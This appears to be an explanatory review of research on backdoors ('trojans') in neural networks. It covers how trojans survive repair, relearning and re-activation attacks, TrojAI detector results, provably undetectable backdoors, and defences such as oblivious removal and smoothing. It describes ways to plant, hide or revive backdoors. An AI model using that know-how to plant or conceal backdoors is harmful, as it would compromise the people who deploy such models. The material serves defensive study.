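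If 300 tests produce no successful attack, the tester can be 95% confident that the attack success rate (ASR) is below about 1%. For n tests without a success, the limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. One success in 300 tests raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The limit applies only to the trigger tested, and only if the test images resemble those the attacker will use. A recipient who doesn't know the trigger has no images containing it to test, and can't make them by guessing. A 5 × 5 square of black and white pixels has 2^25 possible patterns, about 34 million. If 300 random patterns all fail, the recipient can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the patterns work, but more than 300,000 of them still might.

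### Altered triggers

Two studies from 2024 suggest that a low ASR can be misleading even when the tester knows the trigger. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, measured how much of a trojan remains inside a repaired network. (Zhu also led the work on FT-SAM, one of the repairs they tested.) They picked out the neurons in each layer that responded most to the trigger in the trojaned network. They then compared how those neurons behaved on triggered images in the trojaned, repaired and clean networks, using a similarity score S that is 1 for identical behaviour. Their "backdoor existence coefficient" is

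average over layers of (S(repaired, trojaned) − S(clean, trojaned)) / (1 − S(clean, trojaned))

A layer's coefficient is 1 for the original trojaned network and 0 for a clean one. If the clean network's similarity to the trojaned one is 0.4 at that layer and the repaired network's is 0.85, the repaired network's coefficient is (0.85 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.75.

The coefficients were often high in networks with an attack success rate (ASR) near zero. Zhu and colleagues therefore looked for a small change to the trigger that would make it work again. They tested one attacker who could read the repaired network's weights and another who could only send it images and see its scores. The table shows mean results over seven attacks on CIFAR-10. NAD trains the model to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself, and i-BAU trains it to resist a worst-case pattern added to its inputs.

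| Repair | ASR, original trigger | ASR, altered with access to weights | ASR, altered with queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57% | 98% | 72% |
| NAD | 29% | 97% | 54% |
| i-BAU | 7% | 85% | 60% |
| FT-SAM | 4% | 96% | 75% |
| Shared adversarial unlearning | 2% | 91% | 43% |
| Feature shift tuning | 2% | 96% | 55% |

On CIFAR-10, networks that had never had a trojan did almost as badly as the repaired ones. The same search fooled clean networks 85% of the time with access to the weights and 57% with queries, against averages of 94% and 60% for repaired networks, so most of the successes in the table would probably have happened without any trojan. Tiny ImageNet gives better evidence because the gap is wider. The search fooled clean networks 40% of the time with the weights and 14% with queries, and repaired networks 71% and 41% of the time. Part of that gap may come from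 repairs that had failed from the start. Neural Cleanse, for example, left the ASR unchanged on four of the seven CIFAR-10 attacks.

The coefficient measures whether neurons still respond to the trigger, but a model can respond to a trigger without doing what the attacker wants. The language-model agents that Huang and colleagues trained to announce a trigger and decline the attacker's action would presumably score high. Still, Zhu and colleagues found that altered triggers usually worked better where the coefficient was higher, so it does seem to reflect something that matters to an attacker. It was relatively low after shared adversarial unlearning, FT-SAM and i-BAU, which all train the network to withstand perturbations, and notably high after feature shift tuning. A recipient can't calculate it, because that requires the trigger and a clean network for comparison.

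The problem also appeared in CLIP. After ordinary fine-tuning, the mean attack success rate was 57%, and it rose to 92% with altered triggers. After a fine-tuning method designed for CLIP, the mean rate was 27%, and it rose to 80% with altered triggers.

Zhu and colleagues don't propose a repair, but they tested adding random noise to every query, which makes it harder for an attacker to refine a trigger. For the network repaired by feature shift tuning, the strongest noise lowered the altered trigger's ASR to 58% but also lowered accuracy to 67%.

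### Relearning a trojan

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) used a better control, a clean network given the same fine-tuning as the repaired ones. The team had developed feature shift tuning and, like Zhu, included their own method in the test. They fine-tuned the networks for five passes over 1,000 images, of which at most a few dozen had the trigger and the attacker's label. The repaired networks quickly learned the trojan from these few examples, while the clean network barely learned it.

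This happened with all five repairs they tested: ANP, i-BAU, FT-SAM, feature shift tuning and BTI, which recovers a trigger and trains the network to ignore it. After the extra training, the ASR averaged about 82% for ANP and 85% for feature shift tuning. The repaired networks must have kept something that a clean network lacks, since both were trained on the same examples.

One repair remained effective after the relearning test. When Min and colleagues fine-tuned trojaned networks on images with the real trigger and correct labels, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 1.3% after the repair and 2.2% after relearning. A recipient who doesn't know the trigger can't make this repair. It also differs slightly from removal, because the network learns resistance to the trigger in addition to losing its trojan response.

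The relearning test requires access to the weights, so an outsider couldn't use it to attack a deployed model. But people often train a downloaded model further on images from the web. If an attacker has placed a few triggered images among them, a trojan that seemed gone could return, with far fewer poisoned images than it took to plant it.

Min and colleagues also built an attack that changes only the images. It raised the ASR on repaired networks by an average of 66 percentage points and had little effect on clean ones. That comparison is less convincing than the relearning test because they designed the attack to avoid affecting clean networks. Their first version fooled clean networks too, so they penalised changes that worked on a network repaired with the real trigger, which they used as a substitute for a clean one.

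To explain the difference between repairs, they mixed the weights of the trojaned network, w₀, with those of the repaired one, w₁:

(1 − t) × w₀ + t × w₁

At t = 1 the mixture is the repaired network, and lowering t moves it back towards the trojaned one. With the ordinary repairs, the ASR rose above 20% once t fell below one half. With the repair that used the real trigger, the ASR stayed low until the trojaned network made up more than 80% of the mixture. The ordinary repairs had stopped at the first point where the trigger failed, which was still close to points where the trigger worked.

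Their proposed remedy, path-aware minimisation (PAM), pushes the weights further along this line. It minimises the loss at

w + ρ × (w₀ − w) / ‖w₀ − w‖

where w is the current set of weights. This resembles SAM, except that the nearby point always lies in the direction of the trojaned network, where the trojan is stronger. The training data are clean images and images with the trigger that BTI recovers, all with correct labels.

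With 5% poisoned data on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, the ASR was 2.2% after PAM and 4.6% after the relearning test, and accuracy fell by two points. On Tiny ImageNet the ASR rose from 1.6% to 7.5%, with a worst case of 14%, and accuracy fell by five points. PAM depends on the quality of the recovered trigger, so it shares the weaknesses of trigger search. Min and colleagues set ρ to 0.9 for two of the CIFAR-10 attacks and 0.5 for the other two, but a recipient would have to choose ρ without knowing the attack. They suggest raising ρ while clean accuracy stays above a chosen level, and report that the results change little once ρ exceeds 0.3.

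### Running a detector on the repaired model

A recipient could instead run a trojan detector after the repair and accept the model if it passes, but TrojAI's results are a reason for caution. Reese and colleagues tested detectors that teams had submitted to three rounds of image classifiers, in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, running each detector on the models from all three rounds. Many did well only on their own round. The San Diego team's detectors for the December round did well on it and poorly on the other two, and SRI's detectors for the February round didn't generalise to the earlier ones.

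The Purdue team's detectors for the first round did poorly on the last one. Some of its final submissions did well on both rounds and reasonably well on the one between them, but by then the team had already worked on models from the earlier rounds. The early detectors' results on later rounds are therefore a better guide for recipients, who need a detector that works on a kind of trojan its designers have never seen.

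Combining detectors improved results in the December 2020 round. The test team fed the outputs of 17 detectors from three teams into a simple classifier, which reached a cross-entropy of 0.15. Classifiers restricted to one team's detectors had cross-entropies 0.08 to 0.23 higher, which is worse. But the test team had fitted the classifier to other models from the same round, so this doesn't solve the problem of transfer.

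A further difficulty is that repair may weaken a trojan without removing it. Reese and colleagues tested detectors on models whose trojans had never been strong. For question answering, most of the weak trojans scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on the round's measure of attack success, while the original test set required more than 0.75. The detectors still performed well, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05. For language models, the four best detectors all scored a perfect 1.00 on the original test set. Their results varied widely on 12 models whose triggers all had an ASR below 95%, and the worst did no better than guessing.

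None of those models had been repaired, and a repair might leave different traces than weak training does. Reese and colleagues also found that detectors were very sensitive to a model's accuracy, learning rate and number of training passes, all of which a repair can change.

### Trojans that nobody planted

Some of the detectors' false alarms may have come from natural trojans, which are exploitable shortcuts learned from ordinary data. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier for aerial photographs that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An adversary who knew this could build a pitch on a military base, and the classifier might then label the base as a school.

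To look for such cases in TrojAI's models, the test team picked out the clean models that at least half of the teams' detectors had wrongly labelled as trojaned. In most rounds, these made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models. In one round there were 36 out of 252, and half of those 36 were trained on the same data set of grocery reviews, one of 11 in use. In several rounds, the mislabelled models had also received more adversarial training than other clean models. These patterns don't prove that the models had exploitable shortcuts, because the detectors may have been developed using few or no models of that kind.

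A more direct test used traffic-sign classifiers. The team searched for patches that made each network misread signs, whether or not it had a trojan. Large patches nearly always worked, mainly because they acted as a new sign. Smaller patches covered 5% to 15% of the sign, as the planted triggers did. Excluding those that had rediscovered a planted trigger, the smaller patches worked about as well on clean networks as on trojaned ones, and none placed on a sign had an attack success rate above 80%, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked.

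The difference is large enough to justify treating a planted trojan as a separate problem. But patches can also fool networks without trojans, so it is unreasonable to call a repaired model clean only if no patch fools it. A fairer standard is that it should be no easier to fool than a comparable model that nobody attacked. Zhu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 look much less alarming by that standard, but Min and colleagues' relearning results still look bad.

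### Trojans that no efficient test can find

Better tests would help with ordinary trojans, but there are mathematical limits to what testing can show. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest supplier who trains a classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the supplier can slightly change any input to get whatever output they want. The trojan is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

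"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results, which differ in what the tester can see. In the first, the tester can run the model on any input but can't look inside it. The supplier can then add an undetectable trojan to any model, assuming that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a key can produce but that anyone can check. The trojan responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature, so finding even one input on which the original and trojaned models differ would be as hard as forging a signature. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help a tester make new ones, because they share no pattern that can be copied, such as a yellow square.

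The second result is much stronger because it holds even when the tester has the weights and the training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for two simple kinds of model. One is random Fourier features, which passes the input through a fixed set of random waves and learns how to weight the results. The other is a network with a single hidden layer of random units. In both cases, the supplier trains the model honestly on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For random Fourier features, they assume that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. For the network, they assume that a small, faint pattern hidden in random data is hard to find.

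The theorems show that undetectable trojans can exist, which rules out any general method of certifying by testing that a model has no trojan. A model with an undetectable trojan passes every efficient test before the repair, so passing the same tests afterwards is no evidence that the repair worked. The theorems don't imply that trojans planted with poisoned photographs are undetectable, and TrojAI's detectors found many of these. Nor do they give an undetectable trojan for an ordinary deep network whose weights the recipient can read.

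Fine-tuning may not remove a trojan either. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature-based trojans can survive gradient descent, as the silent unit in the earlier example does. They leave open whether the trojans in the second result can be made to survive it.

### Removing a trojan without finding it

An undetectable trojan can still be removed, because some repairs don't require detecting it first. The simplest is to discard the model and train a new one on trusted data. This removes every trojan in the old model, including those that no test could find, but it defeats the purpose of using someone else's model. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare removal without detection to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. They ask when such removal can take fewer resources than training from scratch.

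The approach builds on an older idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program should multiply a number by 7 and keep the last two digits, but an attacker has secretly made it give a wrong answer for 13. To find the answer for 13, the user picks a random number u from 0 to 99, runs the program on 13 + u (dropping any hundreds) and on u, and subtracts the second answer from the first. With u = 40, the program returns 71 for 53 and 80 for 40. The difference is −9, and adding 100 gives 91, which is 7 × 13.

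Only two of the 100 values of u, 0 and 13, lead the user to the bad input, so the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. A majority vote over three independent draws reduces this to about 0.1%. The user never learns whether the program had a fault or where it was. The method works because the correct answers follow a known rule that links each input to many others, and the attacker can't corrupt the answers to all of them without making the program visibly inaccurate.

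Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to three kinds of prediction problem. In the first, each input consists of many yes-or-no values, and all combinations are equally likely. If yes counts as 1 and no as −1, any function of these inputs can be written as a weighted sum of products of the values. They assume that the true labels are close to a function in which every nonzero weight is reasonably large. This covers shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few of the values. The defender uses the suspect model only to identify which products matter, then estimates their weights from fresh labelled examples. Any accurate model yields the same list of products, whatever the attacker did to it, so the new model is essentially independent of the attacker's choices. For some of these functions, the method is faster than learning from scratch.

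The second kind has labels close to a linear function of the inputs, which are spread evenly over a region without dents or holes. To predict the label of an input x, the defender picks two random points on a line through x, chosen so that each, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the region. The suspect model is therefore probably right at both. The defender extends the line through the model's two answers to estimate the label at x, repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. This needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

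The drawback is that this method magnifies the model's errors. In many dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume is close to its surface, so both points tend to be far from x and close to each other, and extending the line magnifies any error. The basic guarantee requires the model's error on most inputs to be 20n times smaller than the error the defender will accept, where n is the number of values in each input. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 values, an acceptable error of 0.1 means the suspect model has to be accurate to within about 0.0000016 on most inputs. A second version, which assumes that the noise in the true labels is random and harmless, magnifies errors less and prevents the attacker from pushing predictions systematically in one direction. There is a similar method for the third kind of problem, in which the labels are close to a polynomial, but its errors grow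 faster as the degree rises.

These proofs cover every possible trojan, which no experiment can do. The defender doesn't need to assume anything about the attacker, and can check with a modest random sample that the suspect model is accurate on average. But the proofs depend mainly on an assumption about the true labels that is far from realistic for photographs or text. Whether an image shows a stop sign isn't close to a linear function of its pixels, and real images aren't spread evenly over any simple set. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that similar methods might work on real systems. They also show that no method can meet their definition of security for every distribution of data, so some assumption of this sort is unavoidable.

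### What a smoothing certificate guarantees

Randomised smoothing also comes with a proof, and it makes no assumption about the labels. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the most common prediction. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the usual guarantee is that if a share p of the noisy copies get the winning label, every input within a distance of

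σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

gets that label too, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This holds for any network, with or without a trojan.

Placing the yellow square, which has a norm of 5, over a black patch changes the image by a distance of 5. If 99.9% of the noisy copies of a clean stop sign get the right label, Φ⁻¹(p) is 3.09, and certifying protection at that distance requires a σ of about 1.6. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so few networks could recognise anything through that much noise. Smoothing can certify protection against faint triggers, but usually not against a sticker, because it changes the image too much.

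The defender therefore needs to know the largest change the trigger can make, as Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out in 2022. An attacker who knows the noise level can choose a trigger that exceeds it. The 2024 study raises a second objection, that an attacker with a particular input in mind can make the network wrong on that input and on everything near it. The noisy copies then agree on the wrong label, and the certificate guarantees that label for nearby inputs too. The method for linear functions avoids this problem by querying the model at points spread over the whole region, where the attacker can't corrupt much without lowering the model's overall accuracy.

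Reese and colleagues mention another use of smoothing, which adds noise during training. This may suit whoever trains the model, but a recipient can't use it because the model is already trained when they get it.

### When a defence is possible

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies the general question using a game between an attacker and a defender. The defender in this game screens inputs and does not repair the model.

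1. The attacker chooses a class of ordinary inputs and an original function f, which labels each input 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks the trigger, a random input from that class.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function that gives the wrong label on the trigger but differs from f on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender gets either f with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

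Both functions must come from a family that the defender knows, and the defender can read the full code of whichever function they receive. The trigger must be random, because attackers who could choose it could make the two cases look alike, and no defence would be possible.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's chance of winning depends on the family's VC dimension, d, a measure of how flexible the family is. It is the largest number of inputs that the family's functions can label in every possible way. The best achievable chance of winning is 1 minus a constant multiple of d × ε, and never less than one half, so the defence works when ε is much smaller than 1/d. Surprisingly, a trojan that affects fewer inputs is easier to defend against, because a function whose behaviour changes on only a tiny set of inputs has to be an unusual member of its family.

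The defence in the proof draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, learns a fresh function from these labels and applies it to the input being checked. It repeats this many times and rejects the input if most of the fresh functions disagree with the suspect one. Suppose ε is one in 100,000 and d is 100. Each sample then has about 20,000 inputs, and at least four in five samples contain no input that the trojan affects. With enough repetitions, the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time.

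Christiano and colleagues describe this as "a kind of regularization", since it replaces the suspect function with a more normal one that behaves similarly. Weight decay on a released model starts from the trojaned weights and has to shrink them, whereas the fresh functions are built from scratch using only the suspect function's behaviour on ordinary inputs, so a silent unit isn't copied into them.

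The theorem doesn't transfer easily to real networks. The defence requires the trigger to be a random photograph, and a stop sign with a yellow square isn't one. Each vote also needs a sample much larger than the network's VC dimension, which for a deep network can exceed the number of weights. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, that could mean hundreds of millions of photographs per vote.

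A further obstacle is that the learning method in the proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any family that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples. The reverse doesn't always hold, and defending a decision tree can take much less computing time than learning one. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. If all inputs are equally likely and the tree has 1,000 leaves, at most 0.1% of inputs reach leaves 20 or more tests deep. A trojan that affects very few inputs has to involve a deep leaf in the original tree or the altered one, so the defender can reject inputs that need too many tests, in no more time than it takes to run the tree once.

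No efficient defence exists for the family of all circuits of reasonable size, if two cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that programs can be efficiently obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that nobody can tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behaviour. An attacker can then hide an exception for one input in the code, and even a defender who has both the code and the trigger can do little better than guess whether the exception is there.

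Neural networks can simulate such circuits, so no efficient defence can work for every network an attacker could build. Ordinary training may produce a much narrower range of networks. Christiano and colleagues leave open which circuits can be defended efficiently, even among those with only a few layers of logic.

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin reach a similar conclusion less formally in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which describes how an attacker can plant a trojan by editing weights directly. They argue that no complete defence against such attacks exists, because an attacker who knows the recipient's defence can run it before releasing the model and keep editing until the trojan survives. Most repairs that look for a typical trait of trojans are vulnerable to this tactic.

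The argument is strongest against defences that keep most of the released weights. Training from scratch leaves the attacker no weights to edit, provided the data, code and random numbers are trustworthy. The methods for linear functions and shallow decision trees also withstand an attacker who knows how they work, because their security depends on the true labels and on random choices the defender makes after receiving the model. Nobody has found an equivalent method for the deep networks that people download.
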